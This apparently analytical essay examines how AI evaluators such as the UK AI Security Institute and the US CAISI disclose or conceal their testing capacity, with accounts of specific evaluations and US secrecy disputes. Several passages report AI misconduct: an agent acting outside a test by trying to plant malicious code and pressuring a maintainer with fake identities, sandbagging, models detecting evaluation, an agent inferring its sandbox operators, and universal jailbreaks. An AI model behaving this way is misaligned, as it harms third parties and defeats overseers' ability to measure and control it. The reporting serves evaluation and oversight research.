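This works only if the amount of enforcement is uncertain and people respond mainly once the risk reaches some critical level. Hernández and Neeman cite some evidence from policing that such a level exists. In a 1974 experiment in Kansas City, doubling police patrols had almost no detectable effect on street crime. When researchers later doubled patrols in small crime hot spots in Minneapolis, total crime fell by 6% to 13%. Even then, partial disclosure isn't always best. In another of their examples, each increase in resources is just enough to protect one more district, and the later districts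 matter more. In that case, the city should always reveal exactly how much it has.

An evaluator's capacity varies too, as AISI's did when it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Under the parking model, AISI might have deterred more by sometimes announcing full testing during a pause, if developers knew in advance how often it would do so.

But drivers in a city see many announcements and many parking tickets, and can compare the two. Developers see a few announcements a year from an evaluator and couldn't tell whether it was keeping to its rule. Hernández and Neeman expect the press to catch an authority that cheats, so they think a patient authority would protect its credibility. But the press would find it hard to check a classified testing schedule. Citizens and legislators also use an evaluator's statements to judge how safe a model is, and announcing full testing when there was hardly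 any would mislead them.

### Unused powers and silence under criticism

Some regulators have a reputation for strength without often showing it. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on research that classified 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law. One group, the "benign big guns", had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks and seize gold. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, whose approach has been described as "regulation by raised eyebrows", could shut down a station by revoking its licence.

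Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator needs mild sanctions, such as warning letters and fines, as well as severe ones. If its only sanction is to take a television station off the air, nobody will believe it would do that over a minor offence. A range of sanctions also makes it harder for a company to predict which one it will face, which leaves the regulator room to bluff. They suggested that a regulator should occasionally publicise a case in which it raised the penalties step by step against one stubborn company, since industry gossip would spread the message to the others.

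The data could not show whether the big guns achieved better results than other agencies. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite asked how far regulators could bluff their way to an "image of invincibility" and left the question to future fieldwork.

AI evaluators would find this image hard to copy. A regulator's power to revoke licences is written in law, so a company has to guess only whether the regulator will use it. AI developers must also guess whether an evaluator would notice a problem, and AISI and CAISI have no licences to revoke. They do have some influence over developers' reputations. Ayres and Braithwaite describe interviews with executives of large companies that had been through publicity crises over alleged wrongdoing. The executives cared deeply about the bad publicity, although serious financial damage was not widespread. Embarrassment may therefore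 deter a developer even if its customers stay, as long as the evaluator finds something and can publish it.

There is better evidence on when regulators choose to speak. Maor, Gilad and Ben-Nun Bloom (2013), in *Organizational Reputation, Regulatory Talk, and Strategic Silence*, analysed how Israel's banking regulator responded to publicly expressed opinions about it between 1998 and mid-2009. They coded the content of its responses and compared them across its areas of work. The regulator tended to stay silent on issues where it generally had a strong reputation and on issues outside its jurisdiction. It tended to respond on core issues where its reputation was weaker or still developing.

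The regulator was quiet where it was strong, which is the reverse of what unravelling predicts. The finding and the theory are compatible if the audience already has other evidence. Banks that had dealt with the regulator for years didn't need a press statement to know what it was good at. AI evaluators are only a few years old, so developers and the public have much less evidence of what they can do, and silence is riskier for the evaluators. The study also covers only one agency's replies to criticism, and replying to criticism is different from deciding whether to publish technical facts.

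What the regulator said also depended on the criticism. Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom (2015), in *Organizational reputation, the content of public allegations, and regulatory communication*, extended the period to 1996–2012. When critics called regulation too lenient, the regulator was more likely to admit a problem, but it mostly blamed others. When critics called regulation excessive, it was more likely to deny the charge. A regulator's reply therefore does not necessarily disclose its weaknesses.

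Maor's *Taking Stock* describes similar behaviour at the US Federal Reserve, which in some circumstances gave more attention to subjects where its reputation was weak or new. Central banks can also use silence to avoid awkward subjects. *Noisy politics, quiet technocrats* (Braun and Düsterhöft, 2025) examines more than 11,000 speeches by 18 central banks. The banks that were buying bonds and other assets on a large scale to stimulate the economy were strategically silent on house prices, exchange rates and climate change.

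An agency may be silent because it is confident or because the subject is uncomfortable, and outsiders can't tell which from the silence alone. Maor adds that politicians may have pressed the agency to say nothing. Keeping silent also takes organisation, including central control of communications and penalties for staff who break the rules, so a silent evaluator may be well managed without being good at testing.

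### Which capabilities to reveal

Armed forces have a similar problem with secret weapons and sensors. These can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about them, but an enemy that learns too much can find ways to counter them. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that a state in a long peacetime competition can benefit from revealing some secret capabilities. The case for revealing a capability is stronger when the state could easily replace it and its rivals couldn't counter it quickly or cheaply.

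Their 2017 article gives examples of both. In the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very well and kept this secret, because the Soviet Union could respond by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States took years to recover some of its tracking ability. In 1983 the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. It had other ways of listening, and the Soviet forces would have found it slow and expensive to change their procedures.

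States can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long report that in the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were effective, but apparently fed it false information about the technology. Holmes (2020), reviewing their work in *Article Review 145*, recommends much the same approach, but without relying on false information. A navy might show that it can hit a ship at a certain range and keep the missile's technical data secret. An evaluator could likewise report that it got past a model's safeguards within a few hours and withhold the method. It shouldn't give out false information, because it needs developers to cooperate and legislators to trust it.

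The military rule needs one change to fit AI developers. Any enemy countermeasure is bad for a navy, but a developer may respond to a disclosure by making its model safer, which is what the evaluator wants. The evaluator should therefore conceal whatever a developer could counter with little effort and without reducing the risk. The table applies the revised rule to each layer of technical capacity.

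| Layer | Likely countermove | Reveal | Conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers and access | Refusing consent, which developers can do anyway | Powers, level of access and time allowed | Login details and the security of systems holding unreleased models |
| Staff, money and computing | Slow and expensive | Totals and broad areas of expertise | Identities of staff in sensitive teams |
| Coverage | Moving safety staff into the areas under test | Areas it can test and how many it tests per model | Its choice of areas for the next model, and serious gaps |
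| Methods | Little against general methods, but quick patches against particular attacks | Software, statistics and general procedures | Working attacks and the most effective elicitation techniques |
| Detection limit | Exploiting a known blind spot | The most difficult faults and abilities it has detected | Faults it would miss, until it can detect them |
| Test items | Training a model on the answers | Subjects and number of items | Questions, tasks and grading rules |

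The advice on coverage applies only if the evaluator can test enough areas to deter developers without telling them which ones. As the speed-trap model showed, an evaluator with less capacity does better to announce a shortlist of the areas it will test.

Staff and budget totals are the safest facts to reveal, but they can mislead. Holmes recounts the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships in the Cold War looked invincible because missiles, guns and antennae crowded their decks. American ships kept their missiles inside the hull and looked less impressive, although their technology was far superior. Staff numbers are visible in the same way, so a large evaluator with poor elicitation could look better than a small one with excellent tests.

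The detection limit is the hardest layer to decide on, because citizens need it to interpret a clean result, but a developer in a hurry could exploit it. If the developer already knows about a gap, secrecy mainly keeps the public uninformed. The case for secrecy is stronger for gaps the developer couldn't have noticed, and it weakens once the evaluator has closed them.

Secrecy also causes problems inside government. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many players lack access to some of the relevant secret programmes and have to trust that they would work. One wargamer called these capabilities "magic pixie dust". Ministers who don't know what an evaluator can detect would be in the same position when deciding how to respond to a new model. Holmes also warns that weapons kept entirely secret may perform badly because nobody can practise with them under realistic conditions.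 Similarly, tests that no outside expert has examined may have faults their designers never noticed.

### When a weak evaluator bluffs

A weak evaluator may be tempted to bluff. In the earlier example with 20 risk areas, an evaluator that could test only three secured all 20 by pretending it could test five. An honest shortlist would have secured only 14, so the bluff protects six more areas for as long as it lasts.

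The bluff's value depends on what happens after developers expose it. If the evaluator could go back to its shortlist and secure 14 areas again, it would lose nothing by trying the bluff first. But developers who have caught the evaluator exaggerating may not believe the shortlist either, and the evaluator might then secure no areas at all.

Suppose the evaluator tests ten models in a row. With the honest shortlist, it secures 14 areas on each, or 140 in total. If it bluffs, it secures 20 areas on each model until developers find out. If there is a 20% chance of exposure after each model, and exposure ends its credibility, it secures about 89 areas on average. Bluffing secures more than the honest shortlist only if the chance of exposure is below about 8% per model.

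Nobody has measured that chance for an AI evaluator, but there are reasons to think it is higher than 8%. A developer that knows of a fault in its own model can check whether the evaluator's findings mention it, so each test gives the developer new evidence about what the evaluator misses. In Ayres and Braithwaite's account, regulators had room to bluff because companies found it hard to predict penalties. Developers don't have the same difficulty observing tests.

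Silence is less risky than a false claim, because an evaluator that says nothing about its abilities can't be caught lying about them. In the disclosure-cost example, silence also helps the weakest evaluators, because developers assume they are as capable as the average silent evaluator. But it helps only while developers have little other evidence of what an evaluator can test, and they collect more with every model.

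The public has no such evidence, so a bluff is likely to deceive citizens and legislators for longer than it deceives the companies. Legislators who believe an evaluator is already strong have less reason to give it the money, staff and powers it needs to become strong.

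## The UK AI Security Institute: published results, withheld tests

At first, AISI treated nearly all of its methods as confidential. It has since published results, software and statistics, but still keeps most of its test items private.

### From confidential methods to named models

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute said it kept the details of its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation. It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, leaving out anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security.

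Developers have legitimate reasons to want details of the tests, since they have to fit testing into their release schedules and can't easily dispute findings they can't reproduce. The February statement offered them feedback on their own models, but no guarantee that the feedback was accurate and no details of the methods.

AISI's first technical report followed in May 2024. It covered the cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities of five leading models and the strength of their safeguards, but didn't name the models. Readers learned roughly what AISI could test for. No developer risked embarrassment, so the penalty from publicity in the speed-trap model was close to zero.

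By the end of that year AISI was naming the models it tested. AISI and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on both. In December 2025, AISI again left models unnamed in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 systems, because it wanted to show general trends rather than compare developers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gave transparency, public trust and highlighting AISI's technical work as reasons for publishing, so the report was partly meant to show AISI's capacity.

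The Trends Report disclosed far more about methods than the 2024 policy would suggest. AISI said it normally ran each task ten times per model, and it published the formula for its margins of error. It described two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology, and gave human experts' scores for comparison (48% in chemistry and 38% in biology).

In 2024, AISI cited the risk of manipulation as its reason for withholding details of its tests. In 2025, it withheld its methodology only for high-risk tasks, and cited the risk of misuse. A policy based on misuse lets AISI publish much more, because only some tests contain material that would help an attacker, while any test can be a target for manipulation. AISI still keeps many other tasks private, which suggests that it still worries about manipulation.

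In 2026 AISI published reports on several named models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It published some other results late. The Trends Report estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In February 2026 AISI privately cut its estimate to 4.7 months, but it didn't publish the new figure until May. By then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends. A delay like this gives the government time to prepare, but for about three months the public had a doubling time that AISI already thought was too long.

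### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* shows how much AISI now reveals about a single test.

AISI used two kinds of task. One was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts these challenges into four levels of difficulty, from suitable for a technically minded novice to usually requiring at least ten years' experience. It gave the model five attempts at each challenge, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt at the two easier levels and 50 million at the two harder ones. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert level, at which no model had completed any task before April 2025.

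The other kind of task was an attack on a simulated network. AISI divided The Last Ones, its 20-hour exercise, into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. It gave Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did three times, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps lets AISI compare models even if none of them finishes.

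Because AISI published the number of attempts, readers can work out part of the detection limit. A model that finishes the network one time in ten on average would still fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. Three successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The test can therefore show that a model is able to carry out the attack, but it can't reliably rank two models with similar success rates.

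AISI also reported that the simulation had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The model's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so more tokens would probably have raised its score.

Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second test network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to pass through first, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Without that explanation, readers might have thought the failure showed that power stations and factories were safe from the model.

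AISI did not publish the challenges, how many there were at each level, or the tools and instructions it gave the model. It referred readers to a separate paper that describes The Last Ones more fully, so the outline of that test is public.

AISI has two reasons to keep its cyber challenges private, because a leak could cause either false alarms or false reassurance. If a developer trained its model on the challenges, the model would score higher and look more dangerous. A developer hiding a risk would instead want its model to recognise the challenges and fail or refuse them.

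UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out in July, although the White House had stopped CAISI's own assessment reports in June. It combined The Last Ones with a public test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The strongest models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

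Other researchers can run ExploitBench to check the two agencies' result. If their results match, they have some reason to trust the agencies' results on private tests as well. The agencies also disclosed that the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited them to a few tests, and that their estimate of its overall cyber ability was less certain because it was based on ExploitBench alone.

By July, four closed models had completed The Last Ones, one of them in seven of ten attempts. As more models pass a test, it becomes less useful for telling them apart, and there is less to lose by publishing it. In April, AISI had said it would build harder networks that are actively monitored and respond to attacks. It thereby disclosed that its current tests lacked these defences, but also gave developers notice that later tests would include them.

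### Inspect and the other open tools

AISI has released much more of its software than of its test items. A test in Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, combines a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to a model and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect can give models tools, hold long conversations with them and have one model grade another's answers.

AISI has added to Inspect since 2024. Inspect Evals is a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. A separate toolkit isolates AI agents from the evaluator's other computers, and Inspect Scout searches the records of what agents did. A program called optstop saves computing power by ending a series of runs once the estimate is precise enough.

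These releases let outsiders inspect how AISI runs and scores tests. Engineers can look for bugs in the code, and statisticians can examine AISI's published methods for checking whether AI graders are reliable. The software doesn't reveal the private tasks or how much computing power AISI will use to test the next model.

It also leaves out much of AISI's skill at elicitation. In one experiment for the Trends Report, AISI spent two weeks improving a model's scaffold, meaning the tools, instructions and supporting software around it. This raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold also needed about 13% as many tokens as a basic one to reach a 25% success rate. AISI described the kinds of change it had made but called the scaffold "internal". Two evaluators using different scaffolds could therefore run the same tasks in Inspect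 and reach different conclusions about the same model.

Confidential details can also leak through the tests themselves. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside an isolated environment on its research platform. AISI had taken steps to hide where the agent was, but the agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model can learn unpublished facts while it is being tested, so secrecy can't rule out evaluation awareness.

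### What is public at each layer

AISI's size is the easiest part of its capacity to look up. According to the institute, the science ministry had one AI researcher when AISI's first chair arrived in June 2023. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times that of CAISI. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) called AISI's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

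The table sorts what AISI has disclosed by layer of capacity.

| Layer | Public | Private or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers and access | Testing is voluntary; AISI gets some models before release, and sometimes with safety filters switched off | How long it had with Claude Mythos Preview |
| Staff, money and computing | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year; priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing | How it divides these among risks |
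| Coverage | Cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society | Which tests it will run on the next model |
| Methods | Inspect, statistics and general test designs | Methods for high-risk tasks; its best scaffold |
| Detection limit | Token budgets, numbers of attempts and the hardest tasks models have completed | How often its tests miss a dangerous ability or fault |
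| Test items | Subjects, the size of some question sets and some complete tests | Its private cyber tasks and its chemistry and biology questions |

The list of research areas on AISI's website can be misleading. It omits chemical and biological misuse, but AISI had kept working on the subject and published two studies of biological AI on 26 October 2026. One examined whether filtering a model's training data keeps the model from learning dangerous biology, and the other tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialist biological tools from published papers.

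The most useful figure AISI has not published is how often its tests miss a fault. AISI may not know it, because an evaluator can calculate a miss rate only if it knows which models have the fault. One solution is an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that hide an ability and another team tries to identify them. In 2025, AISI used such a game to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. But a method that catches sandbagging in models built to do it could still miss it in a model that learned it another way.

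### What AISI says its tests cannot show

In the Trends Report, AISI warned that it might be underestimating what models can do. It often couldn't retrain the models it tested, didn't use as much computing power as it could have, and didn't always build custom tools for them. It also warned that success in a controlled test may not carry over to the real world, where delays, costs and technical problems get in the way.

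AISI looked for sandbagging in more than 2,700 records of past tests. It found no model reasoning openly about doing badly on purpose, though a few detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. AISI acknowledged that its automated monitor might have missed some cases. Its detection methods became less accurate when it tried them on a larger model and a more complicated task, possibly because deliberate failures are hard to distinguish from honest mistakes.

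Admissions like these tell developers little that they don't already know, but the public has no other way of finding out.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) contained more embarrassing admissions. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models and let them use the internet. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

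The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security system detected unusual data leaving the network. AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the test as it ran. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and conceded that it was too slow to reconsider that judgement as models improved.

AISI also found that it had given the agent faulty instructions in a number of runs, which led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. Such errors can encourage bad behaviour. They can also distort the measurement, because a model that treats a task as impossible may fail it even if it has the skill to solve it.

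The Incident Report is good evidence that AISI will publish facts that make it look bad. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering the faulty instructions or the missing monitoring on their own. AISI couldn't easily have kept the whole incident quiet, though, since it had to warn the people its agents had contacted and GitHub, which hosted the software project. AISI said it intended to have METR, an independent evaluation group, review the incident, which would give readers an account AISI hadn't written.

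### Faults that developers credit to AISI

OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding vulnerabilities in their documents on GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This is also evidence of AISI's ability, because developers have less reason than AISI to exaggerate its skill. According to Transformer, the documents list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI.

Developers have a stake in what they disclose, though. A company can look responsible by announcing that it fixed faults a government tester found, and it can choose which faults to mention. The absence of CAISI's findings is also hard to interpret. CAISI may have found fewer faults, tested for different things, or reported its findings privately.

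In the Trends Report, AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. AISI also reported that, for requests about biological misuse, finding one took an expert tester 10 minutes on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later.

These times are useful to the public and reveal little to attackers, because AISI left out the methods. But they depend on the testers' skill as well as the safeguards, and a weaker team would have taken longer with both models. A long time is reassuring only if readers have reason to think the testers are skilled, and the faults listed in developers' documents are one such reason.

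### The September 2026 access dispute

In its review of 2025, the AI Security Institute said that developers kept working with it because its tests were "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk". Events in September 2026 showed that good tests were not enough to secure access.

Early that month, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release. Anthropic said the model was available only to certain US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

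On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's request to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them covered all three, according to reports described in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security.

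*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason a senior US official gave Politico for the request: "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy hadn't previously kept AISI out of Anthropic's pre-release testing. Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, while OpenAI declined to comment.

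Anthropic's own documents had credited AISI with finding faults, yet Anthropic still withheld a model from it. The official's reason concerned the companies' nationality and the security of US systems, and better tests would not have changed either. Skill may even be a disadvantage, because a foreign agency that is good at finding weaknesses in an unreleased model will learn things that the model's home government might want to know first.

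The dispute also overlapped with the pause in AISI's highest-risk cyber evaluations, so AISI couldn't have fully tested the September models even with access to them. AISI still had some access, however, and on 28 September it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The US government reversed its request in October, and The Straits Times called this a sign of a softer attitude to international work on AI safety. The newspaper gave no evidence that AISI's abilities had persuaded the government. The reversal allowed companies to share their models but didn't require them to.

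Agreements with more companies would give AISI only limited protection. It has signed agreements with Microsoft and Google DeepMind, but Microsoft and DeepMind's parent company are both American, so the US government could make the same request of them.

The dispute also shows that deterrence depends on an evaluator's access as well as its skill. If AISI would find a certain fault 80% of the time but gets to test only half of all new models, a developer faces a 40% chance of discovery. If the developer knows that AISI won't receive its next model, the chance of discovery before release is zero, however good AISI's tests are. Citizens also need to know when AISI hasn't had access to a model, or they may assume that it tested the model and found nothing wrong. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it had not had access to Mythos 5.1.

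## The United States: from public evaluation reports to a classified benchmark

The US government published less about its tests over time, while AISI published more. In September 2025 and May 2026, CAISI published detailed evaluations of Chinese models. By August 2026, only officials and a few companies had access to the rules for testing new American models.

### CAISI's reports on DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download its models, so CAISI could test them without the company's consent. In September 2025, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models were behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

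CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four leading American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules). Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the gaps were largest in software engineering and cyber security. The DeepSeek models were also far easier to hijack or jailbreak, and they repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones.

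These findings suited the US government, whose AI Action Plan aims to secure American leadership in AI and to assess foreign models. Readers therefore had good reason to check how CAISI reached them, and CAISI published enough to make that possible. For example, it explained that its censorship test measured the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. When CAISI (2025) repeated the test in December with more questions, it referred readers to the September report for the method and warned them not to compare the two sets of scores directly.

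In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subject areas and explained its method in an appendix. Two of the benchmarks were held out, meaning their tasks were not public. CAISI built one of these, PortBench, itself.

Outsiders can repeat the public tests to check CAISI's work. The private tests help to reveal contamination, because a model that does much better on public tasks than on equally difficult private ones may have learned the answers in training. Using both let CAISI show how it tested models without publishing all of its test items. However, a single figure of eight months is a poor guide to any particular danger, because a model could be level with its rivals in one subject and far behind in another.

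### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary testing framework.

The benchmark measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that reaches a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US military and intelligence systems, sets that threshold after consulting other officials. The departments share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", a phrase the order does not define. They must consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but NIST has no vote on the threshold.

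Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early to help protect critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, so public release may come later.

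The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, but the government soon used other powers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive, and Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over the government's AI policy.

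The order itself publicly disclosed some of the government's capacity. The benchmark covers cyber abilities, the NSA director sets the threshold, and the government can have a model for up to 30 days. The order does not require tests for biological weapons or for models that escape human control. It also does not indicate how many people will run the tests or how small a danger they could detect.

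### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. The newspaper cited unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

A temporary pause made sense while officials were still deciding what to classify, since they would not have wanted CAISI to publish the same kind of material. But the 60 days ended on 1 August, and in November NetNewsLedger was still reporting a lack of new assessments.

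The halt was only partial, though. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. CAISI also published a joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 in July and draft guidance on uplift studies in November.

Both models CAISI assessed publicly after the halt are Chinese, and anyone can download them. Publishing these results is relatively safe, since a foreign intelligence service could run similar tests itself. But the public most needs an evaluator's results for closed models, which outsiders can't inspect, and American companies make most of the leading ones.

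### A framework that only companies have read

On 3 August, a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline. The official wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The order classified the benchmark but not the framework, so many observers had expected to read it. The official replied that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

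The White House briefed a group of companies the next day. It had no plans to publish the framework, and companies that weren't at the meetings still didn't know what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that officials nevertheless told the companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote it.

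Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects press reports based on people who knew about the meetings. They describe a 30-day review by officials from several parts of the government, during which the model stays in a high-security environment. The government logs all access to the model and restricts access by the company's employees. The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but apparently doesn't define those terms clearly.

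Open models are exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption covers the kind of model CAISI had been testing in public. A 30-day review before release would do little about a Chinese model whose developer never volunteered it, but the exemption could also let an American company avoid review by making its model open.

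The secrecy is a poor defence against gaming, because the companies with the most powerful models have read the rules. It mainly affects smaller developers and the public. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had left most open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted it to publish the framework. The secrecy is also a serious problem for a voluntary scheme because, according to Semafor, companies that haven't read the framework may decide not to take part.

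Allied governments were not informed either. Axios could not find out whether any would qualify as trusted partners, and a month later the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still secret on 10 September. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats in Congress were still asking for it in October.

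### The freedom-of-information lawsuit

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records and go to court if an agency withholds them without a valid reason. Protect Democracy sent requests to four agencies on 7 August. It asked for the text of the framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the companies taking part. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearing house that works with companies to find and fix software vulnerabilities. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

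The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order a reply by the end of the month. The group argued that the information would soon be out of date, because companies release new models every few weeks or months and each release could involve another decision under secret rules. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) gave the group's broader objection that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress.

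By 15 September, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had released 132 pages, with nearly everything of interest blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages revealed little except that the office's director and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. On the same day, Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint filing with the government.

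The agreement produced no documents. On 30 October, the government refused to release the key records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The government had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and said it couldn't separate out any part that was safe to release. It did provide a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal grounds for withholding it.

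| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers information the government has properly classified to protect national security. The government said releasing the records could cause "grave damage". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the document later, which US rules allow even after someone has requested it. The framework may also refer to the classified threshold, but that would normally justify blacking out a few passages rather than withholding all seven pages.

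Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps confidential. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. That law seems a better fit for information that companies gave the government than for rules that officials wrote.

Exemption 4 covers confidential business information from outside the government. The government said it had drawn the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. Companies have an interest in keeping their customers' names from competitors.

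Exemption 5 covers internal discussions and legal advice. It fits the draft order, which includes a discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch. It fits the framework less well, because the White House had called the framework complete. The protection for internal deliberations generally ends when officials adopt a policy. But Exemption 5 also protects some presidential communications, including final ones.

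The first message about trusted partners in the index dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so the government was deciding who could have early access before it had finished writing the rules. The index lists only the draft order as covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and it lists no terms for companies taking part in GOLD EAGLE.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. American judges usually give weight to an agency's judgement about national security, so Exemption 1 is probably the hardest for Protect Democracy to overcome. If a court rules for the government, the government may lawfully withhold the framework but could still choose to publish it.

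### Which secrets the security reasons justify

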